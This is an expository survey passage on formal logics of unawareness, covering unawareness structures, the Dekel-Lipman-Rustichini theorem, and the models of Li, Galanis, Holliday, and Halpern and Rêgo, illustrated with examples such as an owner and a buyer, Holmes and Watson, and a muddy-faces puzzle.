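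The event $S_\ell^\uparrow$, that the lawsuit happens or does not, contains the six states of $S_\ell$ and $S_{\ell n}$. Its negation contains no states, and neither does the negation of $S_n^\uparrow$. But the two contradictions require different concepts, so the model has a separate empty event $\emptyset^S$ for each space $S$.

"And" is the intersection of two events, as usual, but "or" is narrower than the union. The event that the lawsuit happens or the innovation succeeds contains only $\ell n$, $\ell\bar{n}$ and $\bar{\ell}n$, because expressing it requires both concepts. The state $\ell$ is in $[\ell]$ but not in this event, so, unlike in ordinary logic, $[\ell]$ does not imply "$[\ell]$ or $[n]$". This is appropriate for the owner, who could know that the lawsuit will happen without ever having thought "the lawsuit or the innovation".

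### Possibility sets in poorer spaces

At each state $\omega$, agent $i$ has a possibility set, which may lie in a poorer space than $\omega$. We write it $\Pi_i(\omega)$ to distinguish it from $P_i(\omega)$, which represented implicit knowledge in the awareness-set model. The possibility set must meet five conditions.

- Confinement: if $\omega \in S$, then $\Pi_i(\omega) \subseteq S'$ for some $S' \preceq S$. All the states an agent considers possible lie in one space, which is no richer than the space of $\omega$. Otherwise the owner could consider both $\ell$ and $*$ possible, and we could not say whether the owner has the concept of the lawsuit.
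- Generalised reflexivity: $\omega \in \Pi_i^\uparrow(\omega)$. If we reduce the real state to the agent's vocabulary, the result is one of the states the agent considers possible. Otherwise the owner could "know" that there will be no lawsuit when there will be one.
- Stationarity: if $\omega' \in \Pi_i(\omega)$, then $\Pi_i(\omega') = \Pi_i(\omega)$. The agent has the same possibility set in every state it considers possible. Otherwise the owner could know something while considering it possible that the owner does not know it.
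- Projections preserve ignorance: if $\omega \in S'$ and $S \preceq S'$, then $\Pi_i^\uparrow(\omega) \subseteq \Pi_i^\uparrow(\omega_S)$. Erasing part of a description does not give the agent any knowledge or awareness. Otherwise the owner could know of the lawsuit at $\ell$ but be unaware of it at $\ell n$. The states in which the owner knows of the lawsuit would then not extend upward, so they would not form an event, and no other agent could know whether it holds.
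- Projections preserve knowledge: if $S \preceq S' \preceq S''$, $\omega \in S''$ and $\Pi_i(\omega) \subseteq S'$, then the projection of $\Pi_i(\omega)$ to $S$ is $\Pi_i(\omega_S)$. Erasing part of a description does not remove knowledge that the poorer space can still express. Otherwise an owner who is aware of everything could know of the lawsuit at $\ell n$ but be unsure about it at $\ell$. Someone without the concept of the innovation would then picture an owner who does not know of the lawsuit, although the owner does.

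The last condition is the most debatable. According to Schipper, Spyros Galanis dropped it to study how unawareness can impair an agent's reasoning about what others know.

### Knowledge, awareness and the impossibility theorem

An agent knows an event if the event holds in every state that the agent considers possible. It is aware of an event if those states lie in a space that can express the event:

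$$K_i(E) = \{\omega : \Pi_i(\omega) \subseteq E\}$$
$$A_i(E) = \{\omega : \Pi_i(\omega) \subseteq S(E)^\uparrow\}$$

If no state meets the condition, the result is the empty event $\emptyset^{S(E)}$. Unawareness is the negation of awareness, $U_i(E) = \neg A_i(E)$. The formula for knowledge is the same as in the standard model, but $K_i$ now stands for explicit knowledge, because $E \subseteq S(E)^\uparrow$ implies that an agent that knows $E$ is aware of it.

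Heifetz and colleagues prove that $K_i(E)$ and $A_i(E)$ are events with the same base-space as $E$, so we need only the concept of the lawsuit to think about whether the owner knows of the lawsuit. It also follows that Modica and Rustichini's definition of awareness is correct here. An agent aware of $E$ considers possible only states in which $K_i(E)$ or $\neg K_i(E)$ holds. Its possibility set is the same in all these states by stationarity, so either $K_i(E)$ holds in all of them or $\neg K_i(E)$ does. The agent therefore knows $E$ or knows that it does not know $E$.

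The proof of Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini's theorem starts with $U(E) \subseteq U(U(E)) \subseteq \neg K(\neg K(U(E)))$. Both steps are still valid. An agent still never knows that it is unaware of $E$, because it would then have the vocabulary to express $E$ and so be aware of it. But $K(U(E))$ is now $\emptyset^{S(E)}$, and its negation is $S(E)^\uparrow$ rather than the set $\Omega$ of all states in all spaces. The right-hand side is therefore $\neg K(S(E)^\uparrow)$, which by the definition of awareness is $\neg A(E)$, or $U(E)$. The chain reduces to $U(E) \subseteq U(E)$, which is not a contradiction.

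For the tenant, "I do not know that I am unaware of radon" holds in every state that can express radon. "It is raining or it is not raining" also holds in states that cannot express radon, so the two sentences describe different events, and she can know the second without being aware of the first. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini had ruled out states that belong to neither an event nor its negation, an assumption they called "real states".

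Heifetz and colleagues show that treating all nine states as one large space, with the same possibility sets, would not give the same result. At $\ell n$ the owner would consider only $\ell$ and $\bar{\ell}$ possible. Neither is the real state, so the owner would seem deluded. The theorem would also apply to this flattened model. In the unawareness structure, $\ell$ is the real state described in the owner's vocabulary, so the owner's view is incomplete but not mistaken. No agent in the structure ever knows the negation of an event that holds.

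### The owner and the buyer in four spaces

The possibility sets of the owner and the buyer depend only on the space in which a state lies.

| Space of the state | Owner's possibility set | Buyer's possibility set |
|---|---|---|
| $S_{\ell n}$ | all of $S_\ell$ | all of $S_n$ |
| $S_\ell$ | all of $S_\ell$ | $S_\emptyset$ |
| $S_n$ | $S_\emptyset$ | all of $S_n$ |
| $S_\emptyset$ | $S_\emptyset$ | $S_\emptyset$ |

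The outsider places the real state in $S_{\ell n}$. There the owner's possibility set is $\{\ell, \bar{\ell}\}$, so the owner is aware of the lawsuit, does not know whether it will happen, and has no concept of the innovation. To see what the owner thinks about the buyer, we look up the buyer's possibility set at $\ell$ and $\bar{\ell}$, which is $\{*\}$ in both cases. The owner's model therefore consists of $S_\ell$ and $S_\emptyset$, and the buyer's consists of $S_n$ and $S_\emptyset$. Each attributes to the other a model with the single state $*$, in which a share is worth $100.

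Now let the real state be $\ell n$. Does the owner know that the buyer is unaware of the lawsuit? We work from the inside out:

1. The event $[\ell]$ has base-space $S_\ell$, so the buyer is aware of it only in states where the buyer's possibility set lies inside $S_\ell^\uparrow$, the union of $S_\ell$ and $S_{\ell n}$.
2. The buyer's possibility sets all lie in $S_n$ or $S_\emptyset$. No state meets the condition, so $A_b([\ell]) = \emptyset^{S_\ell}$.
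3. The negation of this is $U_b([\ell]) = S_\ell^\uparrow$.
4. The owner's possibility set at $\ell n$ is $S_\ell$, which lies inside $S_\ell^\uparrow$. So $\ell n$ is in $K_o(U_b([\ell]))$, and the owner knows it.

The event $[n]$ has base-space $S_n$, and the owner's possibility sets lie in $S_\ell$ or $S_\emptyset$, never inside $S_n^\uparrow$. So $A_o([n]) = \emptyset^{S_n}$ and $U_o([n]) = S_n^\uparrow$. This set contains $\ell n$, so the owner is unaware of the innovation at $\ell n$. But the owner's possibility set there, $S_\ell$, does not lie inside $S_n^\uparrow$, so the owner does not know that they are unaware of it.

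The second and third rows of the table make the model suitable for more than one agent. Modica and Rustichini had already used several spaces for a single agent in 1999, and in their model the agent's possibility set at any state of a poorer space stays in that space. The state $\ell$ describes a lawsuit of which the buyer is unaware. The owner considers $\ell$ possible, but the buyer never does. If we simply added a buyer to Modica and Rustichini's model, the buyer's possibility set at $\ell$ would lie in $S_\ell$, and the owner would have to think that the buyer is aware of the lawsuit.

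### Equivalence with awareness sets

In 2008 Halpern and Rêgo proved that unawareness structures and awareness sets can describe the same situations, provided the models with awareness sets use partitions and obey the two usual restrictions on those sets.

To turn an awareness-set model into an unawareness structure, we make one copy of all its states for each vocabulary. A projection takes a state to the same state in a copy with a poorer vocabulary. An agent's possibility set contains the states it cannot rule out, taken from the copy whose vocabulary is the basic propositions that the agent is aware of and that the current copy can express. A sentence about knowledge and awareness is true at an original state if and only if it is true at that state in every copy that can express it. For the owner and the buyer, this method gives sixteen states rather than nine, because the copy for the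 lawsuit contains two states with a lawsuit and two without, but the extra states do not change which sentences are true.

The theorem also works in the other direction, so the axioms for explicit knowledge that characterise awareness-set models also characterise unawareness structures, provided we count a sentence as valid when it is true in every state where it can be expressed. The choice between the two kinds of model is therefore a matter of convenience, at least when awareness amounts to a vocabulary.

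Awareness sets are more flexible, because they can also represent limits other than missing concepts. They also need fewer states. Ten basic facts can turn out in 1,024 ways, but if we allow every combination of facts, an unawareness structure needs 1,024 spaces, which together contain at least $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ states. However, Schipper points out that unawareness structures require no formal language, and that we can read the states in the poorer spaces as the agents' own descriptions. This is why economists prefer unawareness structures for games, where each player has to analyse the situation from their own point of view.

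### Questions instead of facts

Jing Li's 2009 model starts from a list of yes-or-no questions. A full state answers every question on the list. At each full state, an awareness function gives the questions that the agent has in mind, and the agent's subjective state space contains every combination of answers to those questions. For example, the questions "Will the lawsuit happen?" and "Will the innovation succeed?" produce four full states. An agent who has only the first question in mind has a subjective space with two states, "yes" and "no".

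An event in this model is a set of full states together with the questions needed to describe it. The agent is unaware of the event if its list lacks any of those questions. A possibility set of full states represents the agent's implicit knowledge. As with awareness sets, explicit knowledge is implicit knowledge plus awareness. Li's model resembles awareness sets because it treats awareness separately from information, and unawareness structures because it gives the agent a smaller space of its own. Questions are an intuitive way to represent awareness, since an agent that lacks a concept cannot ask about it. Schipper reports a proof by Sander Heinsalu that, for one agent, the model is as expressive as awareness sets.

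Adding a second agent is the difficult part. Heifetz and colleagues found a limitation in an early version for several people, from 2003: anyone who is certain of the answers to all the questions they have in mind must also know which questions everyone else has in mind. So an owner who was certain that the lawsuit would happen could not wonder whether the buyer had thought of it. In an unawareness structure, the owner can wonder about this. We add states in which the lawsuit happens but which differ in where the buyer's possibility set lies, and let the owner consider all of them possible.

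### Partial possibilities

Holliday keeps coarser and finer descriptions but returns to a single space. Its members are possibilities, which may leave some questions open. They are ordered by refinement, where one possibility refines another if it settles at least what the other settles. We can reuse the nine states of the owner and the buyer, with $\ell n$ refining both $\ell$ and $n$, and everything refining $*$. However, $\ell$ is now a partial description that leaves the innovation open, whereas in the unawareness structure it is a complete description in a smaller vocabulary.

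The negation of a set of possibilities $E$, written $\neg E$, contains the possibilities that have no refinement in $E$. $E$ is an event if it contains all refinements of its members and every possibility outside $E$ has at least one refinement in $\neg E$. The possibility $\ell$ is again in neither $[n]$ nor $\neg[n]$, but "$[n]$ or $\neg[n]$" now holds at $\ell$, because every full refinement of $\ell$ is in one of the two. Events obey ordinary logic, and $[\ell]$ once more implies "$[\ell]$ or $[n]$".

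Awareness depends on a separate list of the possibilities that the agent can entertain. The agent is aware of $E$ if it can distinguish $E$ from $\neg E$ within every possibility on the list, meaning that the list also contains the coarsest refinements of that possibility in $E$ and in $\neg E$. This must hold at the real possibility and at all its refinements. Suppose the owner can entertain $*$, $\ell$ and $\bar{\ell}$. The coarsest refinements of $*$ that settle the question of the lawsuit are $\ell$ and $\bar{\ell}$, which are on the list, so the owner is aware of the lawsuit. The coarsest refinements of $*$ that settle the question of the innovation are $n$ and $\bar{n}$, which are not on the list, so the owner is unaware of the innovation.

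In this small version, the owner's list is the same in every possibility, so the event that the owner is unaware of the innovation is $\Omega$. The owner knows $\Omega$, and so counts as knowing about this unawareness. To prevent this, we have to include possibilities in which the owner is aware of the innovation. Holliday does so in an example where one player in a game is unaware of the other's third move. In this model, the player is also unaware of being unaware of the move. The model has 37 possibilities, which generate 1,048,576 events.

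Unawareness structures avoid the problem because each of their events includes a vocabulary. Holliday shows that each such event amounts to a pair of a set of states in the richest space and a vocabulary, so two events can hold in the same full states but differ in vocabulary. Holliday regards this as a real departure from the usual notion of an event. Standard results about events, such as those of probability theory, therefore do not carry over automatically.

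The two models also differ on whether an agent that knows "$E$ and $F$" must be aware of both $E$ and $F$. In an unawareness structure, awareness of "$E$ and $F$" implies awareness of $F$. Holliday rejects this for events. A student may be aware of the event that Ann and Bob play a Nash equilibrium, in which neither could do better by changing only their own move. Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, a more general notion that lets players coordinate on a shared signal. The event "they play a Nash equilibrium" is therefore the same as the event "they play a Nash equilibrium and a correlated equilibrium", but the student may never have heard of correlated equilibrium.

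Holliday's model works better when agents make mistakes. It can represent the overconfident investor, who is aware of the firm's profitability but wrong about what he knows. An unawareness structure that meets all five conditions cannot, because an agent that is aware of $E$ and does not know $E$ must then know that it does not know $E$. Oliver Board, Kim-Sau Chung and Schipper studied structures without generalised reflexivity and stationarity in 2011, but if the agent can be wrong, $K$ stands for belief rather than knowledge. The unawareness structure is simpler for the owner and the buyer, who make no mistakes.

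### Implicit knowledge returns

The original unawareness structures had no implicit knowledge, which Schipper had found hard to interpret. Belardinelli and Schipper (2023) later added it in *Implicit Knowledge in Unawareness Structures*. They give each agent a second possibility set, $\Lambda_i(\omega)$, which lies in the same space as $\omega$. These implicit possibility sets partition each space. The projection of $\Lambda_i(\omega)$ to the space in which the agent reasons must equal the explicit possibility set $\Pi_i(\omega)$. An agent implicitly knows an event if the event contains $\Lambda_i(\omega)$, and explicit knowledge is again implicit knowledge plus awareness.

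An agent's explicit knowledge does not determine its implicit knowledge. At $\ell n$, the owner's implicit possibility set could be all of $S_{\ell n}$ or only $\{\ell n, \bar{\ell}n\}$. Both sets project onto $S_\ell$, so the owner's explicit knowledge is the same in either case. But in the second case the owner implicitly knows that the innovation will succeed, without having any concept of the innovation.

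There are also limits on what the owner can implicitly know. For example, if the owner's implicit information distinguishes $\ell\bar{n}$ from $\bar{\ell}\bar{n}$, it must also distinguish $\ell n$ from $\bar{\ell}n$. Otherwise it would reveal the lawsuit at $\ell\bar{n}$ but not at $\ell n$, even though both states project to $\ell$, where the owner's information must be the same.

We can also derive the explicit possibility set from the implicit one by specifying the space in which the agent reasons and projecting the implicit set to that space. Belardinelli and Schipper use this to answer the complaint that only outsiders can use an awareness-set model. They replace the single model with one model for each vocabulary and link the models by maps that erase the missing concepts. A sentence has the same truth value in every model that can express it. The buyer can then use the model for $n$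 without seeing anything about the lawsuit.

Belardinelli and Schipper use a dinner conversation between an economist and a computer scientist to debate whether the notion of implicit knowledge is worth having. The economist objects that implicit knowledge is untestable, because asking the owner about the innovation makes the owner aware of it, so the answer reveals only explicit knowledge. The computer scientist replies that a system's designer may know what information it contains without having to test for it. The computer scientist also suggests comparing two states of mind that differ only in awareness, to isolate the effect of awareness on behaviour. The economist concedes that this would be useful and observes that projections supply such pairs. This comparison seems the best reason to keep the notion, though Schipper's earlier objection remains that becoming aware changes the agent's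 state of mind.

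## What one agent can think another agent knows

The buyer is wondering about the innovation, but the owner of the firm thinks the buyer has nothing to wonder about. The owner cannot discover this mistake by thinking harder because, by confinement, the possibility set that the owner attributes to the buyer lies in the owner's own space or a poorer one. An agent can therefore attribute to others only knowledge that it could express itself, so it underestimates the awareness of anyone who is aware of more than it is.

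### Following a chain down the spaces

To follow a longer chain, we look up one possibility set after another. Suppose the real state is $\ell n$, and we want to know what the owner thinks the buyer thinks the owner is aware of.

1. At $\ell n$, the owner's possibility set is $\{\ell, \bar{\ell}\}$, which lies in $S_\ell$.
2. At both of these states, the buyer's possibility set is $\{*\}$, which lies in $S_\emptyset$. So the owner thinks that the buyer is aware of neither the lawsuit nor the innovation.
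3. At $*$, the owner's possibility set is also $\{*\}$. So the owner thinks that the buyer thinks that the owner is aware of neither.

The owner has thought of the lawsuit but realises that the buyer, who has not, cannot credit the owner with the thought.

Now suppose that the owner is aware of both the lawsuit and the innovation, but does not know whether either will happen. The owner's possibility set at any state is then the whole space containing that state. The buyer is as before. At $\ell n$, the owner reasons in $S_{\ell n}$ and finds the buyer reasoning in $S_n$. The owner's possibility set at both $n$ and $\bar{n}$ is all of $S_n$, so the owner thinks that the buyer thinks that the owner is aware of the innovation and nothing else. The buyer's view of the owner is incomplete but not false, and only the owner can tell that it omits the owner's awareness of the lawsuit.

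Each step in a chain can remove vocabulary but never add any. If each agent's awareness does not vary across the richest space, as is true of the owner and the buyer, the vocabulary left at the end of a chain is the vocabulary all its agents share. Repeating an agent therefore removes nothing further.

### Being aware of another's awareness

Schipper lists several properties that Heifetz and colleagues proved for unawareness structures with more than one agent. Two of them hold for any agents $a$ and $b$ and any event $E$:

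$$A_a(E) = A_a(A_b(E))$$
$$A_a(E) = A_a(K_b(E))$$

Agent $a$ is aware of an event $E$ exactly when $a$ is aware of the possibility that another agent $b$ is aware of $E$, and exactly when $a$ is aware of the possibility that $b$ knows $E$. This is because the events that $b$ is aware of $E$, $A_b(E)$, and that $b$ knows $E$, $K_b(E)$, have the same base-space as $E$, and an agent's awareness of an event depends only on the event's base-space.

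The properties concern what an agent can entertain, and imply nothing about what it believes about the other agent. The owner is aware of the lawsuit, and so is aware of the event that the buyer is aware of it, but knows that this event does not hold. The properties also inherit the idealisation that Elliott criticised, since they assume that every agent has the concepts of the other agents and of their knowledge.

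It follows that mutual awareness implies common awareness. Let $F$ be the event that everyone in the group is aware of $E$. $F$ has the same base-space as $E$, so everyone who is aware of $E$ is also aware of $F$. If everyone is aware of $E$, then everyone is aware that everyone may be aware of it, and the same argument applies at every higher level. Mutual knowledge does not imply common knowledge, which is why the muddy children needed their father's announcement.

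Common awareness is also weaker than common knowledge that everyone is aware. Suppose the buyer has thought of the lawsuit, but the owner considers it possible that the buyer has not. The two have common awareness of the lawsuit, because each can entertain every thought about who is aware of it. But the owner does not know that the buyer is aware of it, so the owner cannot rely on the buyer to take it into account.

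### Taking another's awareness for granted

An agent in an unawareness structure can miss much about other agents, but whatever it knows about them is true. Li's *Interactive Knowledge with Unawareness* (2008) extends the question-based model to several agents and allows them to be wrong about each other.

In a story version of one of Li's examples, Alice and Bob have each read a contract that contains an exit clause. If Alice has dealt with contracts before, she has looked for an exit clause and found it. If she has not, it has never occurred to her to ask whether there is one, even though the clause is on the page in front of her. The only question Bob has in mind is whether the contract has an exit clause. He has never wondered about Alice's experience with contracts, or about whether she could fail to think of exit clauses.

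There are two questions, one about the clause and one about Alice's experience, so there are four full states. Bob's own space has only two states, "clause" and "no clause". Each stands for two full states, and Alice has the clause in mind in only one of the two. Li's rule is that Bob thinks Alice is aware of every question that he has in mind himself and that she has in mind in at least one of the full states that look the same to him. Li argues that Bob considers the question relevant and Alice a relevant person, so if it has not crossed his mind that she could be unaware of the question, he will assume she is thinking about it.

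So if Alice is inexperienced, Bob "knows" that she knows about the clause, although she does not. Li proves that, under conditions that keep every agent's picture of the others coherent, this is the only way such a mistake can arise:

$$K_i(K_j(E)) \subseteq K_j(E) \cup \big(U_j(E) \cap K_i(\neg U_j(E))\big)$$

If $i$ knows that $j$ knows $E$, then either $j$ does know $E$, or $j$ is unaware of $E$ and $i$ thinks $j$ is aware of it. Li calls the second case false interactive knowledge. The word "knowledge" is defensible because Alice does know about the clause in the situation as Bob conceives it, but in ordinary terms Bob has a false belief.

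Unawareness structures exclude this case. Their conditions on projections require Alice to be aware of the clause in both of the full states that look the same to Bob, or in neither. To let her awareness vary, we would have to split each of Bob's two states into one where she is aware of the clause and one where she is not. But then Bob would have the concept of her being unaware of it, which he lacks in the story.

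### Common knowledge between agents who miss things

Aumann's test for common knowledge, that an event holds in every reachable state, is too weak for Li's agents. An event can hold in every reachable full state while one of the agents has never thought of it. Li therefore adds a clause about awareness. Let $R(\omega)$ be the set of full states reachable from $\omega$. The new test for common knowledge of $E$ at $\omega$ is:

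$$R(\omega) \subseteq E \quad\text{and every agent is aware of } E \text{ at every state in } R(\omega)$$

An event that passes this test is common knowledge, provided that each agent's information consists of separate pieces about separate questions. But an event can be common knowledge without passing. If Alice is experienced, she and Bob both know about the clause, and both have only that question in mind. In the picture they share, neither could fail to know about the clause, so it is common knowledge. Yet the second part of the test fails, because Bob's information does not rule out the full state where Alice is inexperienced and unaware of the clause.

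The first part can fail too. In another of Li's examples, Dorothy and Charlie both know that it is raining. A hearing problem would prevent Charlie from telling that it is raining, but he does not have one, and neither of them has thought of the possibility. The rain is common knowledge between them. But Dorothy's information does not rule out a full state in which Charlie has a hearing problem, and from that state we can reach one in which it is dry. If Dorothy thought of hearing problems, she would no longer know that Charlie knows it is raining, and the rain would no longer be common knowledge. Unawareness can thus make mutual knowledge common, because the agents do not think of reasons to doubt what the other knows.

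Li's test becomes exact under two further conditions. First, what an agent can learn about one question must not depend on the answer to another, which excludes Charlie. Second, whether an agent has a question in mind must not depend on the answer to another, which excludes Alice. These restrictions are strong because what people know usually depends on their eyesight, their experience and where they were standing, and others often fail to consider such things.

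When Alice is inexperienced, the clause is common knowledge only from Bob's perspective. Li calls this subjective common knowledge, and shows that an event is common knowledge exactly when it is subjective common knowledge for every agent. The distinction doesn't matter in the standard model, because nobody can know that an event is common knowledge unless it is. It matters here because Bob will act on what he thinks is common knowledge. He might agree to a risky project because he thinks "we can always get out", and be surprised when Alice never mentions leaving.

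### Unawareness of theorems

Li's agents credit others with knowledge those others lack, whereas the agents in Galanis (2011), *Unawareness of Theorems*, fail to credit others with knowledge they have. A theorem here is a link between facts, such as "if the dog did not bark, there was no intruder."

Someone has stolen a horse from a stable and killed its keeper, and Holmes and Watson want to know whether a thief broke in. Let $b$ stand for "the dog barked" and $t$ for "a thief broke in". The dog would have barked at a thief, so only three combinations of $b$ and $t$ are possible.

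| State | Barking | Break-in | Holmes cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| $bt$ | yes | yes | $bt$, $b\bar{t}$ |
| $b\bar{t}$ | yes | no | $bt$, $b\bar{t}$ |
| $\bar{b}\bar{t}$ | no | no | $\bar{b}\bar{t}$ |

Watson has not thought of the dog, so he reasons in a poorer space with only the states $t$ and $\bar{t}$, and cannot rule out either. The real state is $\bar{b}\bar{t}$, so Holmes knows that nobody broke in. Watson considers every way he can think of that Holmes might have found out, such as asking a police officer, and correctly establishes that Holmes used none of them, so he concludes that Holmes does not know.

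No unawareness structure with these states can represent Watson's conclusion, because the last of the five conditions requires projections to preserve knowledge. At $\bar{b}\bar{t}$, Holmes's possibility set projects to $\{\bar{t}\}$, so his possibility set at the poorer state $\bar{t}$ must be $\{\bar{t}\}$. But $b\bar{t}$ also projects to $\bar{t}$, and his possibility set at $b\bar{t}$ projects to $\{t, \bar{t}\}$, so his possibility set at $\bar{t}$ must also be $\{t, \bar{t}\}$, which is a contradiction. Galanis drops the condition and lets Holmes's possibility set be $\{t, \bar{t}\}$ at both poorer states, so in Watson's view Holmes does not know which of the two is the true state.

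Without the condition, the states in which Holmes does not know that nobody broke in include $\bar{t}$ but not $\bar{b}\bar{t}$, a fuller description of the same situation, so they do not form an event in the sense of the previous section. Galanis therefore confines each event to a single space and gives each agent a separate knowledge operator $K_S$ for every space $S$. A property called Awareness Leads to Knowledge connects these operators. It applies when $S'$ is richer than $S$ and both can express $E$. If an agent knows $E$ at a state according to $K_S$, then it knows $E$ according to $K_{S'}$ at some fuller description of that state in $S'$. The converse can fail, as it does for Holmes.

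Unawareness can lead two agents to disagree about what a third knows. In an example from Galanis (2007), an earlier version of *Unawareness of Theorems*, it is raining and a woman is in a basement without windows. One observer "knows" that she does not know it is raining, because she cannot see outside. This observer is unaware of a computer in the basement that shows pictures from an outdoor camera. A second observer is aware of the computer, knows that she is too, and so knows that she knows it is raining. The standard model rules out this disagreement because knowledge is always true and the observers cannot both be right. If the first observer had only been unsure whether the basement had such a computer, he would have said that he did not know whether she knew.

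Giving up the condition has an advantage for anyone who wants to isolate the effect of unawareness. In Galanis's model, an agent can be wrong only about what another agent does not know, and only when the other is aware of something the first is not. Ordinary false beliefs could also represent Watson's mistake, but Galanis objects that they would allow every other kind of mistake too, including errors of arithmetic.

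Kubono, Racharak and Tojo, in *Logic of Awareness in Agent's Reasoning*, reach a similar view using awareness sets. They describe two shopkeepers, each deciding whether to open another shop. If a new supply route exists, each is in a position to know the other's decision, but only the first has thought of the route. In Fagin and Halpern's model, the second shopkeeper can explicitly know that the first knows the second's decision, without any idea how the first could have found out. To avoid this, Kubono and colleagues give each agent a separate viewpoint on everyone's awareness and merge the states that look the same from that viewpoint. The second shopkeeper then concludes that the first does not know the second's decision. If the first realises that the second has not thought of the route, the first can also know that the second is wrong about this.

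However, these examples all depend on the less aware agent's confidence. Watson would have to believe that he has thought of everything, that Holmes has missed the same things, or that anything else Holmes has thought of would not help. An unawareness structure can also represent a more modest Watson, who is unsure whether Holmes knows that nobody broke in. We split $\bar{t}$ into two states, one where Holmes knows this and one where he does not, and let Watson consider both possible. The projections then preserve knowledge, and Watson can imagine that Holmes knows without being able to imagine how.

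So the argument for dropping the condition is good when applied to overconfident agents but weak when applied to cautious ones. It also seems misleading to say that Watson "knows" of Holmes's ignorance. He knows it only in the sense of the operator for his own space, but most people would want to know whether Holmes has solved the case.

### A dirty face

Unawareness also affects what agents learn from each other. *The Dirty Face Problem with Unawareness* (Liu, 2008) uses a variant of the muddy children puzzle to compare unawareness with imprecise information. An unaware child has a simpler state space, while a child with imprecise information has a coarser partition of the same space. Liu also uses differences in awareness to explain how people can interpret the same public information differently. *Modeling Unawareness in Arbitrary State Spaces* (Li, 2008) gives a similar example. Someone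 told that it is not sunny will conclude that it is raining if they have thought only of sun and rain, but not if they have also thought of snow.

In the standard puzzle, according to *History of the Muddy Children Puzzle* (2026), a muddy child who sees $k$ muddy faces is uncertain whether there are $k$ or $k+1$ muddy children. But a child who has never thought about whether his own face is muddy is not uncertain, and takes $k$ to be the total.

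To see how this affects the others, suppose Alice and Bob are playing outside and Bob is such a child. Their mother says, "Someone has mud on their face." She rings a bell several times, and at each ring anyone who knows they need a wash should go inside. Bob thinks all this is about other people. Alice assumes he is reasoning normally.

If both are muddy, Alice sees the mud on Bob and stays outside at the first bell. Bob also stays, because he never considers washing. Alice infers that he saw mud on her, because otherwise he would have known that the mud was his. She goes inside at the second bell. She is right to go, but only by luck, because Bob would have stayed even if her face had been clean.

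Suppose that only Bob is muddy. In the standard puzzle, he would see Alice's clean face and go inside at the first bell, and she would learn that she is clean. But if he ignores his mother's puzzling remark, he stays outside. Alice then infers, as before, that she is muddy, and she goes inside to wash at the second bell even though her face is clean.

Alice's reasoning fails at the step from "Bob stayed" to "Bob saw mud on me". That step requires Bob to be aware that his own face might be muddy. Alice assumed he was, just as Bob assumed she was aware of the exit clause. Both children heard all of the mother's public announcement, but it did not give them common knowledge that someone was muddy.

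Imprecise information would affect Bob differently. If he knew that he might be muddy but could not see Alice's face because he had lost his glasses, he too would stay at the first bell, and Alice could misread this if she did not know about the glasses. But he could still learn from her choice, because if his face were clean, she would know that the mud was hers and go inside at once. When she stays, he can infer that he is muddy and go at the second bell. The Bob who has never thought about his own face also sees Alice stay but cannot draw this conclusion. If she is muddy, he is surprised, because hers is the only face he thinks could be muddy and he expected her to go in immediately.

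*Updating awareness* describes two ways an agent can respond to such a surprise. In its example, a trader who lacks the concept of interest rates sees another trader sell, and cannot read the sale as a sign that rates are about to rise. She may ignore it, thinking she might be wrong or irrational. Or she may try hard to make sense of it and so become aware of more. If Bob tried to make sense of his mother's mention of mud when he could see none, he might think of his own face and go inside at the first bell, and Alice would learn the truth.

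A third outcome lies between ignoring the surprise and finding the missing concept. Galanis imagines that the less aware observer sees the woman in the basement do something she would do only if she knew it was raining. If he is sure his reasoning is correct, he has to conclude that she is aware of something he is not, though he cannot say what.

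## Knowing that there are things one is unaware of

When the observer concludes that the woman in the basement is aware of something he is not, he learns that there is something he is unaware of. The models described so far cannot express this kind of fact. They can express that the owner is unaware of the innovation, but not that there is something the owner is unaware of.

### The doctor and the specialist

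Halpern and Rêgo, in *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness*, begin with the example of a family doctor who sends a patient to a cancer specialist. The doctor knows that the specialist is aware of things that could help the patient and that she herself is unaware of. She cannot know which things, because then she would be aware of them. Walker (2011), in *Unawareness with “Possible” Possible Worlds*, calls a belief like hers conscious unawareness and distinguishes it from specific unawareness, which is unawareness of a particular thing.

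To express what the doctor knows, Halpern and Rêgo add variables that stand for sentences, with the quantifiers $\forall x$ ("for every sentence $x$") and $\exists x$ ("for some sentence $x$"). Let $d$ be the doctor and $s$ the specialist. As before, $K$ stands for explicit knowledge. The doctor's knowledge is then:

$$K_d\,\exists x\,(A_s x \land \neg A_d x)$$

The order of the symbols matters. Moving the quantifier to the front gives $\exists x\,K_d(A_s x \land \neg A_d x)$, which means that, for some particular sentence, the doctor knows that the specialist is aware of it and that she herself is not. If basic propositions generate awareness, KU introspection rules out this formula but not the original.

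Halpern and Rêgo let $x$ range over sentences, because awareness sets contain sentences. Letting $x$ range over sets of states, as most logics with quantifiers of this kind do, would not work here. They leave out sentences that contain quantifiers, because otherwise the definition of truth would be circular. For example, to find out whether $\forall x\,x$ ("every sentence is true") is true, we would have to check every sentence, including $\forall x\,x$.

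The sentence "there is something I am unaware of" contains no basic propositions. If agents are aware of a sentence whenever they are aware of the basic propositions in it, then every agent is automatically aware of this one, including people who have never considered the limits of their own concepts. Halpern and Rêgo find this unreasonable for many purposes and propose a weaker restriction, under which an agent can be unaware of the sentence. They still require anyone who is aware of an instance of the general claim to be aware of the claim itself. Without this requirement, in their example, a stockbroker could know that a client is unaware of a coming earnings announcement but not know that there is anything the client is unaware of.

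### Being unsure whether anything is missing

The doctor is sure that she is missing something. Other people are unsure, and this logic has no room for them if we impose the two usual restrictions, that basic propositions generate awareness and that agents know what they are aware of. The doctor's awareness set is then the same in every state she cannot rule out. The list of all sentences is also the same in every state. So "I am aware of everything" is true either in all the states she considers possible or in none of them, and she always knows which. The following sentence, which says that she is unsure, is never true:

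$$\neg K_d\,\forall x\,A_d x \;\land\; \neg K_d\,\neg\forall x\,A_d x$$

Walker gives two examples of reasonable people whom the logic above excludes. Martha, an inexperienced card player, correctly works out from the rules she knows that nobody can beat her hand. She knows all the rules, but she doesn't bet because she thinks there may be others. Eunice, a social worker, has known a family for years. She is confident that she has thought of everything that could be wrong and finds no sign of any of it, so she reports that all is well, but she later turns out to be mistaken. In that logic, Martha would have to know that her awareness is complete, and Eunice would have to know that hers is not.

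The logic dates from 2006, with a journal version in 2009. *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness Revisited* (Halpern and Rêgo, 2009; journal version 2013) fixed a problem in it by giving each state its own vocabulary. A sentence can be true in a state only if that state's vocabulary can express it, and "everything" means every sentence in that vocabulary. Oliver Board and Kim-Sau Chung had independently found the same problem and solution.

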